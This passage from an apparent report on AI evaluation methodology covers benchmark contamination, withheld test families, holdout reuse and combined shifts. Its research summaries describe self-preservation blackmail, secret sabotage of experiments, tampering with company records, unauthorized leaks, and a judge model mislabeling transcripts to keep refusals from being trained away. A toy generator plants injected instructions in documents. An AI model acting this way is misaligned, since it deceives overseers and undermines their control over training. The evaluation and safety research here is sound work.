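|---|---|---|
| The evaluator keeps the items private | Training on those items | Training on similar items from another source |
| The evaluator wrote the items after training ended | Training on the items or on imitations of them | The idea behind them may be older |
| Matched public and private versions give similar scores | Heavy reliance on the public items | Training on the whole family, which raises both scores |
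| The developer describes its training | Whatever the description rules out | Anything the developer left out or did not know |

### Private items and private families

The prompts in a private test set can still come from a published family, as they do in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. *AILuminate* (2025), an earlier safety benchmark from the same consortium, has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 confidential prompts for official grading. Both sets contain 1,000 prompts for each hazard category, so a developer who has trained on the practice set has seen every category. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts to rotate into the official set, which helps to detect memorization but does not test unseen categories either.

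*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, describes how developers can train for a private test without seeing it. The foundation's two earlier benchmarks used coloured-grid puzzles, and their public and private sets were similar. A developer could have a model invent and solve millions of such puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. Its published evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. The model had therefore learned the format, but possibly from the public puzzles.

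The foundation concludes that private tasks must come from a different distribution than the public ones. *Position* (2025), which argues for evaluating AI through competitions, also requires that no individual test item be too similar to any training item.

### Families written after training

The safest test families are those created after the model's release, because nothing written later can have influenced a fixed set of weights. A published training cutoff is weaker evidence because it usually refers to pretraining, and developers may use newer data in later stages. Companies can also update a hosted model without changing its name, so the evaluator should record the exact version.

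This kind of evidence goes out of date quickly because test questions leak into training data. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses questions about annual reports that stayed off the public web until publication, and also compares models with different training cutoffs to look for leaks. It warns that a new benchmark can become partly contaminated within a few months. Leaks can affect even base models, which have had only pretraining. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), one model scored 98.6% on a set of science questions, but only 11.0% when the researchers gave no credit for questions that matched leaked examples. The lower figure is a worst case, since the model might have answered many of those questions correctly without the leak.

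### Matched public and private versions

An evaluator can also write a private twin of a public test and compare a model's scores on the two. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the *inflation gap* of a model $m$ as

$$\text{gap}(m) = \text{score}(m, \text{public}) - \text{score}(m, \text{matched private}).$$

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular public set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and kept them private. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

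Even so, the worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. A model could also overfit and still do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

Other twins give mixed results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports gaps of up to 16 points across 20 models, but warns that the twin may still have been harder even though it passed formal checks. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning, found almost no gap. Ability estimates from its public and private parts correlated at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations.

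However, a small gap is not evidence of shift generalization. The twin belongs to the same family as the original, so a developer who trains on thousands of similar problems will raise both scores. Rewording public items has the same weakness. In a controlled experiment in *CleanScore* (2026), a model scored 19 points higher on benchmark items it had trained on than on items it had never seen. Comparing the original items with paraphrases revealed only about 6 of those points, because the training had also improved the model's score on the paraphrases.

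### What developers disclose

Only the developer knows what went into training, and few developers say much about it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set prevents only one of them. Another can arise during the test, for example if a model with web access finds the answers. None of the documents it surveyed addressed all five, and only 13% reported how much effort went into getting good performance out of the model. The exact counts are uncertain because two outside coders often coded the same document differently, but the gap in disclosure is clearly large.

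An evaluator should ask specifically whether anyone trained on this family, on generated imitations of it, or on data from people who had read its description. The evaluator should also ask whether anyone used scores on it to choose a training method, a checkpoint or a system prompt. The disclosure that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test shows how much a specific answer can change what a score means.

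### A procedure

1. **Define the family.** Write down which change puts an item in it, how to score the items and how many to run. Do this before testing any model that the results will judge.
2. **Search for close copies.** Look through papers, datasets, forums and the developer's own publications for the same mechanism as well as the same wording. If the mechanism is already public, treat the family as published, even if every item is new.
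3. **Calibrate the difficulty.** Run the new family and the published one on models that predate the published tests. Adjust the new items until these models find the two about equally hard, or record the difference.
4. **Run both tests together.** Use the same model version, tools, sampling settings and judge, and mix the two kinds of item in the running order.
5. **Record every exposure.** Note who received which items and when, what the provider promised about keeping data, and what results went back to the developer.
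6. **Retire used families.** Move a family to the published side once its items or description become public, the developer receives transcripts, or the evaluator has used it a preset number of times. It can still serve as the published half of the next comparison.

The fifth step has to include ordinary testing, because running a hosted model means sending every prompt to its provider. ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain its tasks, but it still calls the set it uses to test hosted models "semi-private" because some leakage remains possible.

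### Telling a harder family from a patched one

Suppose a new model fails on 4% of items from a published family and 30% from a withheld one. The withheld family may be harder, or the developer may have patched the model against the published one. A model built before the tests were published can help distinguish these explanations, because nobody could have patched it against them.

| Failure rate | Published family | Withheld family | Gap |
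|---|---|---|---|
| Older reference model | 40% | 44% | 4 points |
| New model | 4% | 30% | 26 points |

The older model finds the two families almost equally hard, so difficulty explains about 4 of the 26 points. The excess gap is

$$(30 - 4) - (44 - 40) = 22 \text{ points}.$$

From the older model to the newer one, the failure rate fell by 36 points on the published family but by only 14 on the withheld one, which is what patching would produce. If the older model had instead failed on 66% of the withheld items, both models would have had a gap of 26 points between the two families, and the withheld family would have looked harder in general.

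The second conclusion depends on the scale, though. The older model's odds of failure (failures divided by successes) are 2.9 times as high at 66% as at 40%. Multiplying the new model's odds on the published family by 2.9 predicts a failure rate of about 11% on the withheld family, but the observed rate is 30%. For the figures in the table, both scales suggest patching. An evaluator should choose the scale in advance and treat a result that changes with the scale as unresolved.

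The reference model must also be capable enough for its scores to be informative. For GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues could find only two suitable models from before GSM8k, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, and both did about equally well on the old and new problems. If a model can solve hardly any problems in either set, equal scores are weak evidence that the sets are equally difficult. In safety tests, an old model may look safe only because it cannot understand the request. It is better to use several reference models of different ability than to rely on one.

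Even a large excess gap does not prove that anyone trained on the published tests. The developer may have used those tests to choose between versions of the model, or the skill they require may have improved faster for unrelated reasons.

### New scenarios after the blackmail test

The blackmail test is a useful case because its history is public. Anthropic had 16 models act as an email agent at a fictional company. In the main experiment, the agent learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and the emails suggested that honest persuasion would fail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic released the code, which made the scenario a published family, and later reduced its own models' blackmail rate to near zero.

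In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues reported failures in four new kinds of scenario. They tested 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but did not include every model in every experiment. They wrote scenarios and used Petri, an automated auditing agent, to simulate the workplace around the model. They then ran fixed versions of three of the scenarios, each 20 times per model, and used GPT-5.5 to classify the transcripts.

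| Scenario | Behaviour counted | Results (runs out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| A lab runs an experiment that the model objects to | Secretly sabotaging it | Gemini 3.1 Pro 11, Kimi K2.6 1, ten other models 0 |
| The same experiment | Interfering without permission but telling the team | From 2 (Claude Opus 4.7) to 13 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| A founder hides a payment to himself from investors | Altering company records that could be evidence | DeepSeek V4 20, Grok 4.3 19, GPT-5.5 13, Claude Opus 4.6 8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0 |
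| A company misreports a safety result | Sending confidential information outside without permission | Claude Opus 4.7 3, six models 1, six models 0 |

In the fourth kind of scenario, models judged transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction. They had to label whether Sonnet had complied, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that transcripts with this label would help to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt instead said that "compliant" transcripts would be the negative examples, Opus gave the wrong label in 3.3% of calls. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave the wrong label in 1% to 14% of calls under the first warning, but the transcripts involved issues that Claude models seem to give particular weight to.

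The judging experiment is the best controlled of the four because the transcripts stayed the same and only the stated consequence changed. It also matters for the other three, since evaluators often use language models to label results.

The case studies show that a near-zero blackmail rate did not guarantee safe behaviour in other agentic scenarios. They do not measure a generalization gap, because the researchers did not run the blackmail test alongside the new scenarios, did not include older reference models, and had searched for scenarios that produced failures. Altering records at a user's request is also a different failure from turning against an employer, so training against blackmail may never have been meant to prevent it. The low rates are also imprecise, since zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

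Lynch and colleagues published the transcripts, so readers can check the classifications. The scenarios may therefore also be in the training data of any model trained after July 2026, and an evaluator should no longer assume that they are unseen.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the causes of a rising score

ARC-AGI-3 measures capability rather than safety, but its designers deliberately made private games that share few mechanics with the public ones. The games are small, turn-based and played on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition.

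The designers also checked for novelty by treating two games as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Evaluators in other fields could similarly check whether one simple defence handles two supposedly different families.

In March 2026, people could solve every game, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best frontier model on the leaderboard, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* list 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

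These models can play games they have not seen before. Several causes would produce the same rise in scores, so we cannot tell from the rise alone how the models gained this ability.

The setup around the model accounts for some of it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tests GPT-6 Astra on the same private games in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and its best score was 62.7%. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, and the best score was 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6. The amount of reasoning also mattered in the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort.

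The scoring rule exaggerates some improvements. A model's score on a level depends on the square of its efficiency compared with a human baseline. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for that level, one that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that matches it gets 100%.

Neither of these explains why GPT-6 Astra did so much better than earlier models on the standard setup. It may be better at learning unfamiliar rules in general. Its developer may also have trained it on large numbers of generated games in the same format, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls *domain-specific overfitting*. The private games would then be new examples of a familiar kind of task. Leakage through earlier tests is another possibility, though probably a smaller one. To separate these causes, an evaluator would need the developer's training records or a test of the same skills in a very different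 format.

The gap between public and private scores is not much help here. ARC Prize monitors it and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of exposure. But the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize states in its testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private set. Until this discrepancy is resolved, it is unclear what gap to expect from a model with no special preparation. The gap also disappears once a model scores close to 100% on both sets, whatever the cause of its high scores.

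### How repeated feedback leaks a hidden test

A hidden test can lose its value even if nobody sees its items. When a developer submits a model, sees the score, changes the model and resubmits it, the new version depends on the hidden items through the score. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how this happens in machine-learning competitions, where leaderboard scores can keep rising without any improvement in true performance.

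Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect with data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label that was effectively a coin flip, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst then took three steps:

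1. Calculate each attribute's correlation with the label in both sets.
2. Keep the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$ in size.
3. Build a classifier that adds up 500 of these attributes, each with the sign of its correlation.

Chance correlations explain why the classifier's accuracy on the hidden set was over 63%. Those that pass the cutoff average about 0.015, so 500 of them push the total towards the correct label by about 7.6. The random spread of the total is $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$. A normally distributed quantity with that mean and spread falls on the correct side about 63% of the time. Each correlation gave the analyst very little information about the hidden set, but together they were enough to fit its noise.

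Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that answers the analyst's questions about the hidden set. If the training and hidden sets give similar answers, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, it returns the hidden answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. With $n$ hidden items, the number of questions can grow exponentially with $n$ as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than $n^2$. *The Generic Holdout* notes that with ordinary reuse and feedback, the number of questions can grow only in proportion to $n$.

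Thresholdout is not well suited to withheld families. Its guarantee covers new items from the same distribution as the hidden set, not new families. It also needs a reasonable first estimate of each answer, but scores on the developer's training data would often be far from those on a withheld family, and these gaps would use up the budget quickly.

It is simpler to give the developer less feedback. The same paper proves that if $k$ bits can describe all the earlier feedback, the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most $2^k$. Take a hidden test with 1,000 independent items. For a model chosen without any feedback, the chance that the test overstates its success rate by 8 points or more is at most

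$$e^{-2 \times 0.08^2 \times 1000} \approx \frac{1}{360{,}000}.$$

After five pass-or-fail results, the bound rises by a factor of $2^5 = 32$, to about 1 in 11,000. If the developer receives five exact scores, each with 1,001 possible values, the factor is about $10^{15}$ and the bound no longer guarantees anything. This is a worst case, and most developers will not exploit every digit. But reporting only pass or fail has little downside, and also makes it harder for a developer to use the test to choose between training runs.

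### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Keeping a benchmark secret makes it harder for outsiders to find bad items, errors by the judge or favouritism towards a paying client. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including its questions, answers and scoring thresholds. They would publish its design, which covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They point to the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose developer keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and validation studies.

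That division works less well for a withheld family, because a developer may need only a clear description to generate training data. The evaluator can publish the rules for sampling, scoring and retirement in advance but keep the definition of the family secret until testing is over. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the definition and items beforehand would let anyone confirm later that the evaluator had not changed them.

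Independent reviewers can examine the secret material in the meantime. A panel of three academics reviews ARC Prize's methods and data security but does not check every result. ARC Prize accepts and discloses donations from AI labs, and it gives donors no special access to private tasks.

Keeping a test set secret is easier to accept if its creators promise to publish it later. Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three open models with different origins reached 95% accuracy on it. They also withheld a few finished problems in case the main set leaked through the companies whose models they tested.

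An evaluator could instead publish part of a family and hide the rest, but the hidden part gives a less precise score. In the simulations of *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), measurement noise is proportional to $1/\sqrt{h}$, where $h$ is the hidden share of the items. Hiding a fifth of the items makes the noise about 2.2 times as large as hiding all of them. The published part also reveals what the family is, so the hidden items can test only for memorization. Keeping the whole family secret for a short time and then publishing all of it is therefore better than publishing a sample at the start.

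## Combining several shifts in one test

A withheld family takes effort to write and loses its value once developers learn what it is. An evaluator can create many more untrained conditions by applying two or more already public shifts to the same test item. A *combined shift* might be a photograph that is both blurred and rotated, or an attack on a chatbot that unfolds over several turns inside a very long document.

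A model can handle two shifts separately and still fail when they are combined, because it often copes with a shift by relying on something that shift leaves intact. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested robot policies in *LIBERO-Plus*. These policies are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Changes in lighting hardly affected several of them. To find out why, the researchers blacked out the external camera. Three policies still completed 43% to 67% of their tasks using the camera on the robot's wrist. When both cameras were blacked out, success fell to almost zero. A change in lighting that does little harm alone could therefore cause failures when a second shift spoils the wrist view.

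Small losses from separate shifts can add up. A classifier that barely recognizes a bus in fog, and barely recognizes it in poor light, may fail when the two are combined. One shift can also change the effect of another. Blurring a photograph removes some of the noise already in it, but none of the noise added afterward.

### Counting and sampling the combinations

Eight shifts give $8 \times 7 / 2 = 28$ pairs, or 56 if order matters. There are 247 ways to combine two or more of the eight, even ignoring order. If each shift is tested at three strengths, the 28 pairs become 252 conditions.

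If that is too many, the simplest way to reduce the total is to keep all 28 pairs and use fewer items for each. Fifty items per pair makes 1,400 in total, which is enough to estimate the average well and to show roughly which pairs are worst. The evaluator can then retest the worst pairs with fresh items, since some will have looked bad by chance.

A *pairwise covering design*, an idea from software testing, applies several shifts to each item so that every pair of shifts occurs together at least once. Call the eight shifts A to H and group them as AB, CD, EF and GH. Joining every two groups gives six sets, ABCD, ABEF, ABGH, CDEF, CDGH and EFGH, which cover all 28 pairs. But each item now carries four shifts, which may make it impossible for anyone to solve, and it is unclear which pair caused a failure on a set like ABCD. The design is best for a quick search for problems, followed by separate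 tests of the pairs in any set where the model does badly.

### Running the test

1. **Specify each shift.** *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing agents trained by trial and error, records where a shift enters, what it changes, by how much, and the random seed. Someone else can then rebuild the same combination.
2. **Test each shift alone.** Use the same items, model version and settings as in the combined test. If a model already fails one of the shifts, its failure on the pair is no surprise.
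3. **Fix the order and strength.** Do this before seeing any combined results. Order can matter for text too: translating a request and then encoding it hides a foreign sentence, but encoding it first leaves nothing to translate.
4. **Have people try the combined items.** Two changes that are harmless separately can make a task impossible together, for example if one moves an object and the other puts an obstacle in front of its new position. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), another robot benchmark, likewise requires that combinations preserve both the task's meaning and its feasibility.
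5. **Compare the result with a reference prediction.**

### A reference prediction

Suppose a model scores 95% on unshifted items, 85.5% under one shift and 76% under another. It keeps 90% of its original accuracy under the first and 80% under the second. If these proportional losses multiply, the prediction for the pair is

$$s_{12}^{\text{ref}} = \frac{s_1 s_2}{s_0} = \frac{0.855 \times 0.76}{0.95} = 0.684.$$

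A measured score of 55% would be 13.4 points below the reference, which would suggest that the shifts make each other worse, while a score of 68% would not suggest this.

This is only a rough guide, because even without any interaction, the score depends on whether the two shifts make the model fail the same items. The following figures assume that the model fails an item under the combined shifts only if it fails that item under at least one shift alone, and that a shift never fixes an item the model fails unshifted. If the second shift causes failures on all the items the first does, the model scores 76% on the pair. If the shifts cause failures on entirely different items, it scores 66.5%. A score of 70% is therefore hard to interpret, but a score well below 66.5% means that the model fails some items it can handle under each shift alone.

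An evaluator who has results for individual items can, and probably should, count those failures directly. The useful figure is the share of items the model fails when both shifts are applied together, among the items it solves under each shift alone. If the model's answers vary from run to run, measuring this takes several runs per item.

When a model can score 25% by guessing, the formula should use the amount by which accuracy exceeds 25%. In a safety test, it should use the rate of safe responses, because multiplying failure rates would predict that two attacks together are less dangerous than either one alone.

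Fei and colleagues made essentially this comparison for pairs drawn from six kinds of change, including camera position, lighting and sensor noise, with 2,000 trials per condition. They measured the covariance between the two shifts among successful runs, which works out to be negative exactly when the pair scores below $s_1 s_2 / s_0$. It was consistently negative. They conclude that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable", but that is a broad claim to base on one policy, OpenVLA-OFT.

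### When a combined score looks wrong

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robot benchmark, tests five policies on ten pairs and ten triples of shifts. It subtracts the score on the hardest single shift from the score on the combination. A negative result does not establish an interaction, as the paper warns. In the invented example, the result would be −7.6 points even if the pair scored exactly the reference 68.4%.

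The published scores also permit a comparison with the multiplicative reference. These are the figures for π0.5, a policy that succeeds in 93.3% of unshifted runs:

| Combination (benchmark's labels) | Each shift alone | Reference | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed task condition and new object colour (S09, S13) | 70.0%, 92.5% | 69.4% | 12.5% |
| Disturbed robot and reworded instruction (D18, D20) | 65.3%, 94.2% | 65.9% | 17.5% |
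| Moved target location and disturbed robot (D02, D18) | 76.9%, 65.3% | 53.8% | 22.9% |
| Changed feasibility and altered robot state (D03, D19) | 19.8%, 78.3% | 16.6% | 73.8% |

All five policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on the pair in the top row, which the paper presents as a dramatic collapse. The benchmark has eight test tasks, so a policy that always completed one and never the other seven would score 12.5%. Five different policies might share a weakness, but it seems at least as likely that the combination made seven tasks impossible or broke their scoring. The same may be true of two other combinations that include S09 and have nearly identical scores. Results for each task would help settle the question.

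The bottom row is odd in the opposite direction, with all five policies doing far better on the pair (60.0% to 80.8%) than on D03 alone (15.3% to 21.4%). The change in D03 may not have taken effect when D19 was also present. An evaluator who looks only for low scores would miss an error like this.

The second row could reflect a real interaction, since rewording the instruction does no harm by itself. However, π0.5 also scored only 21.7% when D18 was combined with two other changes, one of which was also a reworded instruction. D18 may interact with almost any other change, or the combined runs may have used a harsher version of it. Running D18 alone in the same batch would distinguish these explanations. The benchmark's six rounds of human review covered 1,648 task instances with one shift each, so they don't guarantee that the combinations work.

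Not every combination caused trouble. On one triple that included a new object colour, the five policies scored 75.0% to 86.7%.

### Training on six corruptions and testing on 160 combinations

The robot studies tested policies that other people had trained. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) also controlled the training, so they could make sure that a network had seen each image corruption alone but no combination of them. They trained on clean images and on six corruptions applied one at a time: changed contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a 90° rotation and a swirl. They used three datasets: EMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) and FaceScrub (faces).

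Six corruptions make 1,950 ordered combinations of two or more, and 74% of those contain five or six corruptions. A simple random sample would therefore consist mostly of badly damaged images. Mason and colleagues instead included every set of corruptions and sampled only the orders, which gave 160 combinations:

| Corruptions per image | Possible orders | Tested | Accuracy with ordinary training |
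|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6, all in training | Close to that of a network trained and tested on clean images |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | Far above chance, but short of clean-image accuracy on every pair |
| 3 | 120 | 40 | Lower, though still fairly good |
| 4 | 360 | 30 | Often low |
| 5 or 6 | 1,440 | 60 | Rarely above chance |

Some of the pairs, such as inversion with rotation, remove no information, so a perfect classifier would do as well on them as on clean images. The networks' lower accuracy on these pairs is therefore a failure to combine what they had learned. Near-chance accuracy on images with five or six corruptions combined is much harder to interpret without human scores on the same images.

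The researchers compared three ways of training:

- **Ordinary training** fits one network to all seven kinds of image.
- **Contrastive training** adds a penalty that pushes the network to represent an image in the same way under every corruption.
- **Modular training** fits a network to clean images, freezes it, and then trains one extra module per corruption to undo that corruption's effect inside the network. At test time, the researchers apply the module for each corruption in the image.

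Contrastive training helped only slightly. The modular network had the highest average in almost every comparison, though contrastive training was marginally ahead on pairs of corruptions in the face images. But the modular network had an unfair advantage because it needed information about which corruptions each image contained. Its results also varied a lot with the random seed, and on faces it did much worse with another seed. The main results come from the one seed, out of three, that the researchers considered most instructive.

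They also asked whether a network that responds in the same way to each corruption, a property called *invariance*, handles combinations better. For each artificial neuron, take the category that activates it most and let $a_i$ be its activation under single corruption $i$, scaled from 0 to 1, with clean images included as one of the conditions. Let $a_c$ be its activation under the combination. The two scores are

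$$I_{\text{single}} = 1 - (\max_i a_i - \min_i a_i), \qquad I_{\text{comb}} = 1 - \min_i |a_i - a_c|.$$

In one of the paper's examples, a neuron's activation was 1.000 for clean images, 0.998 for images with changed contrast and 0.955 for blurred images, which gives $I_{\text{single}} = 0.955$. With contrast and blur together, the activation fell to 0.638, so $I_{\text{comb}} = 1 - 0.317 = 0.683$. The activation changed little under either corruption alone but a lot under both.

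This was typical. On EMNIST, the median of the first score across neurons had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on combinations, while the median of the second correlated strongly. The one exception was CIFAR-10 under ordinary training, where higher single-corruption invariance did go with higher accuracy. Contrastive training raised invariance only a little, so the experiment is a weak test of what much greater invariance would achieve. Measurements on single shifts, even those taken inside the network, may not predict performance on combinations, so evaluators have to test the combinations directly.

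### Several biases in the training data at once

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, combined shifts by changing the training data instead of the test items. Their test data were always balanced. The training data could depart from that balance in three ways:

- **Spurious correlation.** This is the correlation shift described earlier, for example if nearly all squares are red in training but not in the test.
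- **Low data drift.** Some values are rare in training, such as a colour with very few examples.
- **Unseen data shift.** Some values are missing from training altogether.

Each of five datasets had three attributes that the researchers could manipulate. Applying one of three types of shift to one attribute gives $3 \times 3 = 9$ cases. There are three ways to choose two types and six ways to assign them to different attributes, which adds 18 cases. Using all three types adds another six, for a total of 33 cases per dataset, or 165 across the five. Three uncontrolled real-world datasets brought the total to 168 pairs of training and test data. The researchers compared 26 methods on these pairs, using more than 100,000 models.

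Accuracy generally fell as the number of shifts grew. The exception was spurious correlation, where adding a second type of shift made almost no further difference. Spurious correlation alone was also harder than the other two types together. In these cases the hardest shift determined accuracy, which puts the pair's accuracy above the multiplicative reference as long as the easier shift does some harm by itself. Fei and colleagues found pairs with accuracy below the reference, so evaluators have no general reason to expect it to err in one particular direction.

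Gains on one type of shift tended to carry over to other types and to combinations, even for methods designed for only one type. Standard image alterations, such as random crops and colour changes, helped most consistently. Among networks trained from scratch, the four alteration methods averaged 69.8% across the controlled datasets, against 62.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

The same methods also raised accuracy when there was no shift, so part of this advantage may be general improvement, the effect that Taori and colleagues corrected for. The advantage was less reliable on the real-world datasets, where all four methods did worse than the ordinary network when trained from scratch (48.8% to 52.2%, against 53.9%) but better when they started from pretrained weights (66.5% to 70.3%, against 61.6%).

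The study also addresses a slightly different question from Mason and colleagues'. Jeon and colleagues trained separate models for each case, so they didn't take a model that had handled two shifts separately and test it on both together. Their results can help developers choose a training method, but they can't show that a particular model will fail when two familiar conditions occur together.

### Long documents and several turns

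Inputs to deployed language models are often unusual in several ways at once. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes, the type of classifier that Fomin used on malicious prompts, detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Including long prompts in training took 22 times as much compute, so most of the probes were trained only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

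| Attacks missed | Standard attention probe | Probe chosen for further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 87.9% | 3.0% |
| Several turns | 35.9% | 26.3% |

The standard probe spreads its attention over the whole prompt, so it can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. The chosen probe takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, which solves this problem without training on long prompts.

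These test sets measure the shifts side by side. None of them contains a long conversation of several turns in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually between pasted code files. For the chosen probe, which catches 91.4% of short attacks, 97.0% of long ones and 73.7% of multi-turn ones, the reference is

$$\frac{0.970 \times 0.737}{0.914} \approx 0.78.$$

This estimate is rough because the three sets contain different attacks, and the real figure could well be lower. A window of ten tokens cannot itself connect two remarks hundreds of thousands of tokens apart, although the language model's activations may carry some information from the first remark to the second.

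An evaluator could test prompt length and number of turns together by writing each attack in four versions: short with one turn, short with several, long with one turn, and long with several. The alarm threshold should stay the same as in the single-shift tests. Each version also needs harmless counterparts to measure false alarms, since one probe in the study caught all the long attacks but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

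The same design extends to tools and languages. Each of four shifts (long context, several turns, tool use and an unfamiliar language) can be present or absent, which gives 16 conditions, few enough to test them all. One condition has no shift, four have a single shift and 11 combine two or more.

### Familiar parts in a new combination

Success on a new combination of familiar shifts supports only a narrow claim, as with the single-cell holdout described earlier, because the combination includes no new family of shift. In Mason and colleagues' experiment, a network that mastered all 160 combinations would have shown that it could combine six corruptions at fixed strengths, but it might still fail on a corruption outside those six, such as fog.

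Even that narrower claim fails if the developer trains on the combinations. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) did this by chaining models of natural variation, such as changes in weather or lighting, and training classifiers on the results. They tested the classifiers on four datasets they had assembled, each with two simultaneous shifts. This is a reasonable way to prepare a classifier for known conditions, but a good score then shows only that the training worked on a published combination.

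Failure on a pair of shifts that people can still handle is more informative than success, because it refutes a claim of general robustness just as failure on a withheld family does. Evaluators can make success stronger evidence by using a withheld family as one of the two shifts. For most of the Gemini probes, long prompts were close to a withheld family, while conversations of several turns were familiar. A good score on the two combined would be evidence that the probe can still handle long prompts when the conversation format changes, which testing either shift alone can't establish.

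## Generating new shifts by program or by language model

Combined shifts reuse changes that people have already thought of, and writing a new family by hand is slow. A shift generator can produce as many test items as the evaluator wants, as late as the day of the test. But most generators produce only new items within existing kinds of shift.

### Three degrees of novelty

This toy generator tests whether an office assistant obeys instructions planted in a document. The assistant passes if it summarizes the document without carrying out the planted action.

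```
TOPICS  = 1,000 subjects for an office document
ACTIONS = 200 harmful actions, e.g. "forward this file to an outside address"

make_item(seed, max_position = 20):
    start the random-number generator from seed
    topic    = random choice from TOPICS
    action   = random choice from ACTIONS
    position = random whole number from 1 to max_position
    document = (position + 10) paragraphs about topic
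    insert "Assistant, please " + action after paragraph number position
    return "Summarize this document:" + document
```

The generator can produce 1,000 × 200 × 20 = 4 million combinations. If a developer trains a model on 40,000 generated items, at least 99% of the combinations will still be new to it, so memorizing items hardly helps.

Training on the generator's output still makes the test much easier, though. Every planted instruction begins with "Assistant, please", so a model that learns to ignore sentences with that opening will pass on all 4 million combinations. It may still obey an instruction worded as a note from the user's manager. Testing with fresh seeds won't reveal this shortcut, because every seed produces the same opening.

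| Degree of novelty | Change to the toy generator | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Call it with an unused seed | The model did not just memorize items |
| Parameter outside the earlier range | Set `max_position` to 2,000 and insert only after paragraph 20 | The behaviour extends to stronger versions of the same change |
| New rule of change | Split the instruction between two documents that are harmless separately | The model can handle a kind of change that this generator never made |

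A rule can create a withheld family only if it is new and the developer has not trained on the same rule from another source. Changing a parameter can still make a test demanding, as it did for the image classifiers that struggled when noise became slightly stronger.

### New levels of the same game

Much of the early evidence on fresh seeds comes from video games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games. A program builds each level from a random seed, which determines details including the layout, the artwork and where enemies appear. The researchers trained agents by trial and error for 200 million steps on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on new levels.

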